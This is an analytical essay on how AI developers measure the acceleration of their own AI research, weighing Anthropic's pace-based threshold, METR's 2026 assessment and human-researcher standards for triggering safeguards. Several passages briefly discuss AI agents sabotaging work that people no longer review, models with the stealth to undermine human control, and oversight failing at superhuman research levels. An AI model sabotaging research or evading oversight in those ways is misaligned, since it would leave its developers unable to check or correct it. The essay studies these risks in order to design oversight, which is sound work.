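The weighted average of 1.90 assumes that everyone's output adds up. If each project needs both groups in turn, with juniors accounting for 40% of the time and the strongest staff for 60%, the project goes 1.67 times as fast. If juniors can't start an experiment until a senior has chosen it, and each choice leads to a fixed number of experiments, the laboratory works 1.32 times as fast, however productive the juniors become. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) bases its model on the similar assumption that research tasks complement each other, so that more of one cannot fully make up for a lack of another. But if experiments were waiting for decisions, a laboratory could let juniors make more of the decisions, accepting some loss of quality to avoid losing all the time spent waiting.

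Computing power limits all researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would progress with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. They lowered this to 40% for frontier research, which uses more computing power, and concluded that staff who worked 30 times as fast with the same computers would make progress about seven times as fast.

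Extending the 40% guess to small speed-ups is speculative, but it gives an idea of the size of the effect. If everyone in a laboratory worked twice as fast with the same computing power, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. To double the pace of progress, they would have to work more than three times as fast.

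## Judging the laboratory's pace of progress instead of a person

A developer can avoid converting staff speed into research speed by measuring progress itself. A threshold based on pace is met when AI is improving a stated number of times as fast as it did in an earlier period, so it doesn't need to name a researcher. This ratio is called the acceleration factor. It is two in Anthropic's policy and five in OpenAI's Critical level.

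### Calculating the acceleration factor

Anthropic first measures progress with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. An index can include harder tests as models saturate the older ones.

The analyst then plots each model's score against its date, fits one line to the earlier models and another to the recent ones, and divides the recent slope by the earlier one. *dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) puts the recent slope for Anthropic's models at 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier slope, as METR estimates, the earlier slope was about 15 points a year.

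The last step is to estimate how much of the change AI caused. This requires comparing the present pace with what the pace would have been without AI, which nobody can observe and the fitted lines don't show. Suppose the lines show progress rising from 15 points a year to 30. If better training methods would have raised it to 18 anyway, AI has made progress 1.67 times as fast. If progress would have slowed to 12 because researchers had already made the easy discoveries, AI has made it 2.5 times as fast.

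An advance can look much larger on one measure than on another. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered Model 2, which the company uses only internally. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that this model was just 1.5 points ahead on AECI, or about a month of progress. But Anthropic also tests how often a model can diagnose the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. On this test, called CoBench, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%, so Model 2 closed over a third of the gap between Mythos 5's score and that level.

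### Anthropic's estimates from August to November

In its public August report, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version it had given METR was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

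METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within a few per cent. The public wording was accurate about the central estimate but omitted the most important uncertainty. Under the burden of proof that Anthropic dropped in February, an estimate this close to two would probably have counted as crossing the threshold.

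In a report quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes a doubling of the pace of progress as "a potential early warning, rather than evidence that the threat has already materialized". Anthropic is most concerned about AI research that keeps speeding itself up, so that effective computing power grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. But Anthropic calculated in 2025 that doubling the pace of 2018 to 2024 would already produce about thousandfold growth in a year. The early warning is therefore close to the mildest version of the threat, although one fast year is less dangerous than a pace that keeps rising.

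In a later system card, dated 1 September, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to accelerate its research was "in line with current trends". This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model can match a trend that has itself become steeper. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5, later that month, gave a speedup of at least 1.5, and that the card for a Claude Haiku model gave about 1.7.

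Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and decided that it did not trigger the threshold either. By then METR had published its own estimate.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, contributing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

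METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. The restriction matters because much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. AI could be improving twice as fast at these tasks while its research judgement improves more slowly.

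The main public evidence is AECI. METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. But the interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable analyses by METR gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

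The factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would be a reason to give Anthropic's models more weight.

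METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further over the next year.

According to Mowshowitz, these results surprised METR's team, which had not expected much acceleration. So METR was at least not confirming what it already believed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

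### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

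That is a good reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a laboratory doubled its pace would help others do the same. But although outsiders can argue about the AECI graph, they can't evaluate the 80% figure or the claim about bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the figure and the analysis of bottlenecks.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full evidence for the acceleration is stronger than the public evidence. It may be, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Someone who read the full report would probably have better grounds for believing in the acceleration, but still not a precise figure for it.

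### Acceleration or catching up

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises the most serious challenge to METR's account of the cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. On the ordinary Epoch index, the best models from all developers began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's models accounted for this change. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled.

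The companies each sped up once, by about the same factor and about a year apart. People credited the first speedup to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, not to coding agents, which were not good enough in 2024. nostalgebraist asks why the same explanation should not apply to Anthropic, which may have adopted the method at scale later.

METR's position partly allows for this, since it thinks non-AI factors helped start the acceleration in late 2025 and AI mostly explains why progress is still fast now. That could be right, because gains from a new training method might have faded by the autumn of 2026 if AI assistance had not replaced them. But OpenAI's trend stayed roughly straight after its own break, without AI agents doing much of the work, so a year of fast progress isn't strong evidence of AI assistance by itself. METR's reasons for thinking otherwise are redacted.

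The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Mythos Preview began a new family of models larger than Opus and scored well above the earlier trend. Anthropic does not think AI assistance caused that jump. If an analyst counts only public models, the data could reflect a single jump with no lasting change in pace. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation much less plausible. dprkay replotted METR's graph and agreed that a jump alone does not fit, but found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier slope fits quite well.

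The estimates differ partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | Acceleration factor | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public Risk Report, August 2026 | Below 2 | Research with and without AI assistance |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 | One of Anthropic's leading indicators |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's estimate of its speedup |
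| METR, November 2026, AECI | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's scores before and after October 2025 |
| METR, including all developers' models | 1.4 | The same periods |
| dprkay | 1.63 | Slopes before and after Mythos, apart from the jump |

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

METR published its review of the August Risk Report on the same day as the assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible, since an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

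Cotra went further the next day and argued that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not help with the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra reads the threshold as requiring that Anthropic observe or expect the doubled pace, and that AI automation plausibly explain it. METR reported roughly doubled progress, mostly due to AI, which seems to meet both conditions.

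Anthropic's July wording also compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combine METR's twofold acceleration with its 80% estimate and calculate that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. On this stricter reading, the best estimate is below two, although the uncertainty easily extends above it.

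The answer therefore depends on how sure Anthropic has to be. It would be hard to show whether the factor is above or below two. Since Anthropic makes the decision, doubt favours "not crossed". But the word "expect" favours "crossed". If progress is at 1.9 times the old rate and nothing obvious would stop it from accelerating further, it is hard to argue that Anthropic should not expect it to reach two.

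Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this part of the threshold, and a few days later it released Mythos 5.2 without saying it had crossed the threshold. That decision is the closest Anthropic has come to answering Cotra publicly. Mowshowitz objected strongly to it because METR had just estimated a factor of about 1.9 that could be as high as 3.

Mowshowitz predicted in August that if a model technically crossed a threshold without seeming harmful, Anthropic would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. The events of November do not prove this, because a best estimate of 1.9 or 1.7 is below two. But a developer that wants others to trust its early warnings should probably treat an estimate this close as a crossing, and Anthropic would lose little by doing so, since the consequences in its current policy are light.

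Forecasters reacted more strongly than Anthropic did. Lifland and colleagues calculated that an AI-driven factor of 1.7 was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now everyone in the group thinks it will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A new estimate of the pace changed their forecasts more than most changes of human standard would.

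### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

A threshold of doubling the laboratory's pace of progress doesn't compare AI with any particular researcher, but Cotra argues that meeting it would require AI to make the staff work far more than twice as fast.

If the computing power used in training keeps growing at its old rate, researchers' improvements have to supply all the extra speed. In Anthropic's 2025 estimates, computing power supplied a factor of 4.2 in the 35-fold yearly growth, and improvements supplied a factor of about 8.4. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of that growth, about 1,240-fold, into one. Computing power still supplies 4.2, so improvements have to supply about 296. That is 8.4 to the power of 2.7, so on these estimates researchers must find improvements about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and the rest of the argument uses a wider range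 of 2 to 3 times.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so that discoveries increase with the square root of labour:

D = √(L × C)

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that staff now need to work about ten times as fast.

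Cotra notes that this matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say they get about a 12-fold uplift. The match is weak confirmation, because people in other studies have overestimated how much AI speeds them up. The formula is also sensitive to the exponent assumed for labour. Finding improvements 2.7 times as fast would require about five times the labour if the exponent were 0.6 instead of 0.5, and about 12 times if it were 0.4.

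Even the lower figure is a large gap. A threshold that requires staff to work twice as fast and one that requires progress to be twice as fast could both be called "a doubling", but under these assumptions AI would reach the first well before the second. AI would probably also reach OpenAI's High threshold, which requires it to give each researcher the equivalent of one good engineering assistant, before it doubled the pace of progress.

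### Who leads the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, another measure that does not name a researcher. The figure was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did at least a collaborator's share in over 90% of the work but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents a measure of automation alongside measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The automation measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human. At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise.

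The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the automation level.

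Claude could cover thousands of tasks, far more than a survey of 16 people could, but it also gathered much of the evidence about its own contribution and then graded it. A separate copy doesn't solve this if both copies make the same mistakes. Either could overrate Claude's part in a task because AI work is logged in detail and a decision a researcher makes over lunch isn't. Anthropic could check for this by having staff rate a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. It plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor measures like this one.

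The 26% figure can't be converted directly into an acceleration factor. If Claude did that 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, Amdahl's law would make the whole job only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the acceleration would have to come from the work that Claude shares with people. Which tasks Claude leads also matters. It could lead 90% of them without changing the pace much if the other 10% included every decision about which experiments should get computing power.

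The rise is still striking. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from it that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and that the research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. But the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first, and six months of data give little idea of at what point the rise will slow.

### Advantages and drawbacks of a pace threshold

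A pace threshold avoids most of the problems with describing a person. Nobody has to decide whether a "new hire" has been in the job for one month or six, or whether a contractor's day of work equals a maintainer's. It also automatically weights researchers by how much they affect progress. If AI makes juniors three times as fast but their experiments wait for senior staff or computing power, progress hardly changes and the threshold does not trigger. Progress speeds up if AI helps only the few people who make the most important decisions, even though the median employee reports no gain.

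The main drawback is delay. Suppose that progress doubles overnight from 15 points a year to 30. After a month, the newest model is only about 1.25 points above the old trend. According to dprkay, two of Anthropic's unreleased models differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points from public models with the same dates, so a lead of that size would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. After six months the lead would be 7.5 points, which is much clearer, but the laboratory would have spent those six months above the threshold. METR published its estimate 13 months after the date it gives for the change in trend, and its opinion about the July models nearly four months after the date that opinion concerned. A developer can shorten the delay by forecasting the pace, but only by relying on judgement again.

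The baseline can change the result as much as the choice of researcher does. METR compared Anthropic with its own record from March 2024 to October 2025. If nostalgebraist is right about the two companies' trends, Anthropic's recent pace is only a little faster than OpenAI's after 2024, so measuring against OpenAI's rate would give an acceleration factor slightly above one instead of about two. Anthropic's policy specifies the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and people can reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI's fast period counts.

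Outsiders also cannot calculate the factor, because the case for lasting acceleration depends on scores from unreleased models. They could at least try a published coding task on a public model and compare its result with an engineer's. A pace threshold therefore needs an evaluator like METR inside the company, with the right to publish the main numbers.

Finally, people could lose control of the research even if its pace stayed steady. A laboratory short of computing power could hand almost all of its work to AI while its models improved no faster than before. Human oversight would weaken, but the acceleration factor would remain at one. Anthropic's measure of how much work Claude leads would show the change, as would a threshold based on replacing researchers.

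## The case for the entry-level, mid-career and strongest-staff standards

A human standard can show that AI has taken over work people used to do and understand, which the pace of progress can't show. Which human to name depends on what the developer will do once a model matches that person, and people who argue for different standards often have different actions in mind. A threshold that prompts a developer to start building safeguards should come early, even if this means some false alarms. A threshold that stops development has to come late enough for people inside the company to accept it.

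### The entry-level researcher

The main argument for an entry-level standard is that safeguards take a long time to build. Clymer and colleagues, who don't use this standard, say that most of the safety practices they recommend need over two years of preparation. They want those practices ready by the time strong autonomous research agents arrive, so a developer that starts preparing only then would finish most of them over two years late. An entry-level threshold would give useful early warning if AI can replace a junior researcher well before it can do research unaided.

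A tester can also find plenty of recent junior researchers and projects to compare with a model, because a large laboratory hires juniors every year and their managers assign and judge their work. A laboratory has no such supply of star researchers. Anthropic's surveys, however, made poor use of this advantage.

OpenAI's recent history suggests how early an entry-level threshold might be reached. In autumn 2025 the company set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that it had succeeded. According to 龙's report *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human guidance, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for an intern, so building one triggered no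 duties. In November, OpenAI released a model that it judged to have reached High, the level it defines by comparison with a mid-career engineer.

If the intern level had been a formal threshold, it would have given about two months' warning of the next one. The announcements may not match when OpenAI's models first had these abilities, and an intern who needs well-defined tasks is less capable than a full junior researcher. But these details hardly matter, because two months is so much shorter than two years.

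A more basic objection is that junior work may not be what limits progress. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of how academic scientists use ChatGPT, notes that faster work on some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. Similarly, OpenAI said in September that it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and perhaps to become the new bottleneck.

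OpenAI's November figures are what one would expect if computing power or human decisions limited the number of experiments. In a forum post about the figures, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) points out that researchers' use of coding tools had risen by about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If writing the code had been the main obstacle, ten times as much AI use should have produced many more experiments. However, the experiments may have become larger or better chosen, which a count would miss.

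One reply, an inference that nobody seems to have tested, is that automating junior work would help a laboratory short of computing power a lot by reducing how much it wastes. No laboratory hires a thousand juniors for a week, because it could not recruit or manage them, but it could run a thousand copies of a model that did a junior's job. The copies could not all run large experiments, since they would compete for the same chips, but they could do work that needs little computing power, such as searching the logs of old runs for overlooked results or looking for bugs before an expensive run begins.

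The threshold would matter even if research did not speed up, because people would stop reading much of the code and many of the raw results, which would make sabotage easier. The flat experiment count is therefore a good argument against treating junior replacement as the start of an explosion in progress, but not against requiring better monitoring at that point.

### The mid-career research engineer

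OpenAI explains why it wants a milestone before Critical, but not why it chose a mid-career research engineer to define it. It may have chosen this level because these engineers can work from a goal alone, while junior engineers need a specification. Mid-career engineers also probably carry out most of a laboratory's substantial experiments. A researcher with an assistant at this level can hand over a whole experiment and start thinking about the next one. If every researcher had one, the laboratory could try far more ideas, provided it had enough computing power.

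This is also the only one of the three standards that a developer has declared met under its own framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, found that no model in that family reached High in self-improvement. In November OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra did reach High, but that GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, did not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave the company credit for admitting this "rather than dodging". OpenAI could evidently use the standard to tell two models apart, whereas Anthropic's staff surveys gave almost the same count for two models that clearly differed in strength.

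Even after a verdict, companies can mean different people by "mid-career", so a regulator who finds the term in two frameworks cannot assume the thresholds are equivalent.

"Assistant" is harder to apply, because it can refer to the help a researcher receives or to the worker who provides it. Suppose that a human assistant would raise a researcher's output by 60%. A model that makes half of the researcher's own work four times as fast also raises output by 60%, so it meets the standard if "assistant" describes uplift, even though it can't run an experiment unsupervised. Another model can do everything the assistant does but needs so much direction that the researcher gains only 30%, so it meets the standard only if "assistant" describes replacement.

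Uplift and replacement also call for different safeguards. With uplift, the researcher still sees all the work, and the main concern is that research speeds up. A model that replaces a researcher does whole experiments that people may never examine closely, so it needs monitoring even if the pace hardly changes. OpenAI's wording fits uplift better, but the image of a colleague down the corridor suggests replacement.

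It is possible to measure how much direction people give. Liao and colleagues found that academic scientists followed up about a third of their requests to ChatGPT, for example to check or revise the answer, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. A laboratory could count how often its researchers follow up requests to its agents and compare that with how often they have to correct a human engineer.

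OpenAI could fairly reply that an early milestone doesn't need a precise definition. If the company declares High a few months too soon, it spends money on security and safety research earlier than it had to, which does little harm. Declaring High too late could do much more harm, but that is less likely if staff know the declaration will not stop their work. The reply is weaker for comparisons between companies, which would need a published job description and some sample projects.

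### The strongest staff

龙 reports that decisions about what to work on, and whether to continue a project, made up only a small share of the output of OpenAI's agents in August. People still made most of those decisions. If the judgement of a few senior researchers limits how fast research can go, AI that matches them removes the last human limit. This is close to the outcome developers fear, and it explains why OpenAI puts a "superhuman research-scientist agent" at its Critical level, where it expects its existing oversight to fail.

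A demanding standard also suits a threshold that requires drastic action. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that companies follow the letter of a safety requirement but neglect its spirit when it is very burdensome and seems to reduce risk only a little. He was not discussing which researcher to name, but his argument applies here too. A company is unlikely to halt development because its model can replace a new hire, but it might if the model had better research judgement than anyone on its staff.

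A threshold set at the level of the best human researchers may trigger too late. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post from May 2026, argues that the research-scientist indicator can almost be ignored, because it triggers only after a model already does AI research better than the best humans. Mowshowitz made the same complaint about the beta version of OpenAI's framework. A company that stops developing a model only when it reaches Critical has already built a Critical model. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, he proposed halting as soon as further development might plausibly cross the Critical threshold.

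That proposal is sound, but the developer would then have to ask whether the next model might match the strongest staff, rather than whether the current one does, and forecasts on that question differ by years. The developer would also have to decide how small a chance justifies a halt, since a 5% chance and a 50% chance could lead to very different dates.

Testing is harder too, because few people can serve as the baseline. Suppose a laboratory has ten such researchers and compares their choice of experiments with a model's. The model would have to win at least 15 of 20 comparisons to make luck an unlikely explanation, since a model exactly as good as the researchers would win about half the time and would have only about a 2% chance of winning that many. If the model were modestly better and won 60% of the time, the laboratory would need roughly 150 comparisons to have a good chance of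 detecting the difference. Each comparison can take months because it needs a decision important enough to test senior judgement and a result clear enough to settle who was right, so ten busy people won't complete 150 quickly.

The laboratory could save time by using past decisions whose results are already known, as Anthropic did with moments from its researchers' sessions. But the records usually include results only for the experiments people chose, so a model that preferred a rejected experiment could be right and get no credit.

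Even a clear finding that a model has reached a threshold might not stop development. OpenAI judged that both GPT-6.2 models had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. OpenAI's framework allows this because it requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. For research automation, those safeguards would have to include a way for people to oversee a system with better judgement than theirs, and nobody has shown how to do that.

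### Researchers who already work with AI

All three standards assume that the human stays the same while AI improves, but the way OpenAI's researchers work has changed within months. At the start of 2026, the median researcher made limited use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of them a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. More and more researchers were also running four or more sessions at once.

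Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's agents now do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. The figure is the agents' running time converted into eight-hour days, so an agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still adds a full day. But it does give an idea of how much the job has changed. An engineer who spends the day instructing four agents and reading their results is doing different work from a mid-career engineer in 2024.

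Hiring and training will probably also change, although there is little evidence on this yet. If agents write most of the code, companies have less reason to hire juniors for their coding skill, and new staff get less practice at finding their own bugs. A junior hired in 2028 might be much better than today's at directing agents and much worse without them. The entry-level standard would then be higher than today's if testers allowed AI tools and lower if they didn't.

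People willing to work without AI are also becoming hard to find, as METR learned in its follow-up trial. A tester can still pay people to turn off their AI tools, but those people will be out of practice, which makes AI look more helpful.

Using a fixed baseline year keeps earlier gains in the measurement. Suppose each year's models make staff 1.5 times as productive as the year before, and the threshold is a doubling. Compared with 2024, productivity is 1.5 times as high after one year and 2.25 times as high after two, so AI crosses the threshold in the second year. If the developer updates the baseline every year, the measured productivity is always 1.5 times the baseline and AI never crosses the threshold, however far it advances.

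But a fixed year gets harder to use as time passes. OpenAI compares its researchers with "those researchers' 2024 baseline", and someone who joined in 2026 has no 2024 baseline at the company. Researchers who were there in 2024 have to rely on memory. The work has changed too, and by 2028 a researcher might spend most of the week on tasks that nobody attempted in 2024.

OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology avoids some of this because it refers to tools. Evaluators can list the search engines and textbooks available in 2021 and give them to a new volunteer, whereas they can't recruit a researcher from 2024.

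Statistical agencies have a similar problem with price indices, because the goods in shops keep changing. They compare each year's prices with the previous year's, using goods sold in both, and multiply the results. A developer could do the same with researchers' work by comparing this year's model with last year's on tasks that staff did in both years. This would preserve the link to 2024 without relying on anyone's memory of it. But errors would compound. If every comparison were 10% too high, the combined result after three years would be about 33% too high.

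An updated baseline has one use, as a test of full replacement. A tester can compare a model working alone with a person using the same model. The pair does better as long as the person adds something. When the pair does no better than the model alone, people no longer contribute to that kind of work, regardless of what they could do in 2024. This test gives no early warning, but it would be more practical than searching for people unaffected by AI, because it uses a laboratory's current staff and tools.

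### When the developer sets its own standard

A developer can postpone crossing a threshold by comparing its models to a more skilled researcher, interpreting an unclear term in its own favor, or rewriting the threshold when a model gets close. It can do this without being dishonest, because each decision can seem reasonable to people who would rather not stop their work.

Karnofsky describes this pressure from inside Anthropic. Under the company's old policy, a model that crossed AI R&D-5 would have required security against state-backed hackers, and leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of such a model within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that security in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it so much that the effect would be similar. This created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities".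 Karnofsky does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. That may be right, but the people who felt the pressure are not in the best position to judge how it affected them.

Outsiders have few ways to check. The May post on OpenAI's red line notes that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biology and cybersecurity risks, but that the system card listed no external evaluator for self-improvement. OpenAI's leadership can also reject its internal safety group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 review by a GovAI staff member, says that Google DeepMind's framework does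 not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.2 Astra is evidence on the other side, since the company could probably have found an interpretation under which the model fell short. But the decision also fits Karnofsky's view that honest assessment is easier when the consequences are moderate. High in self-improvement required only security controls, and OpenAI added some monitoring and alignment checks. Mowshowitz called these measures "not nothing" but did not expect them to be enough if it mattered most. One admission at a level with few requirements is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do at Critical.

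Revision can also correct a mistake. Karnofsky argues that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every policy hard to change for any reason. Anthropic's entry-level standard was a fair candidate for revision, because by February 2026 the tests behind it had stopped being informative and staff could not agree on what it meant. But a standard usually proves to be a poor proxy just when models approach it, which is also when the developer has the most to gain from a new one, so outsiders have difficulty telling an honest correction from a convenient one.

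One way to test whether a developer changed its standard honestly would be to require it to keep reporting results under the old standard for the next few models and to explain why it no longer trusts them. A developer making an honest correction would lose little by doing this. Anthropic partly did this for Claude Mythos Preview by publishing one more survey about replacing junior staff, but it did not do so for Claude Mythos 5.

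The May post proposes taking the decision away from developers. OpenAI would halt when an independent body finds that a model's 50% time horizon has passed two months, which is roughly how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading conference accepts. The post describes two months as somewhat arbitrary and the advance commitment as more important.

An outside judge would remove much of the pressure that Karnofsky describes. The two-month threshold is less convincing, because METR's measurements became unreliable at far shorter task lengths and the result depends heavily on the tasks. A model might pass two months on software tasks that are easy to check and still be unable to write the paper. The independent body would have to choose the tasks and the people whose times set the baseline, so the argument about which researcher to use would continue within that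 body.

### Using several standards in sequence

A developer can use more than one human standard. Clymer and colleagues describe two thresholds in sequence, each with its own safeguards, though they intend them as a way to communicate about the risk, not as automatic triggers. OpenAI also has two levels, High and then Critical. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" below its critical ones, for harm that is significant but not severe. None of the new levels covers AI speeding up research. The closest one covers a model whose stealth and situational awareness might let it undermine human control.

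A developer could use the three standards in sequence because they have different weaknesses. AI would meet an entry-level standard early, but that may reveal little about the pace of progress. It would meet a standard based on the strongest staff close to the point of danger, but that leaves no time to prepare. With both, a developer can attach light duties to the first and heavy ones to the second. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act. In Karnofsky's experience, safety goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. This year, a developer can achieve better logging of what agents do, but not security against the best-funded states.

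On this approach, once a model matches a junior staff member, people or trusted systems might have to review all code that agents write for safety-critical work. When AI gives every researcher the help of a good engineer, the developer might have to let an outside evaluator measure the pace of its research. Before a model could match the strongest staff, the developer would have to show that its oversight still worked, or stop. No developer has adopted this set of duties, though each one resembles something a developer already does or has promised.

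A sequence only works if the stages arrive in order and far enough apart, and neither is certain. AI may speed up senior staff before it can replace a junior, so each threshold should trigger its own duties whether or not a model has crossed the earlier ones. Mowshowitz, commenting on OpenAI's beta framework, doubted that Critical autonomy would come long after High. The two months between OpenAI's intern and its first High release suggest that gaps between stages can be very short.

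If so, a developer cannot wait to reach each stage before preparing for the next. It would have to start all the slow work at the first threshold, including work on the safeguards that only the last stage requires. Even then, by Clymer and colleagues' estimate, the developer would need more than two years between the first stage and the last.
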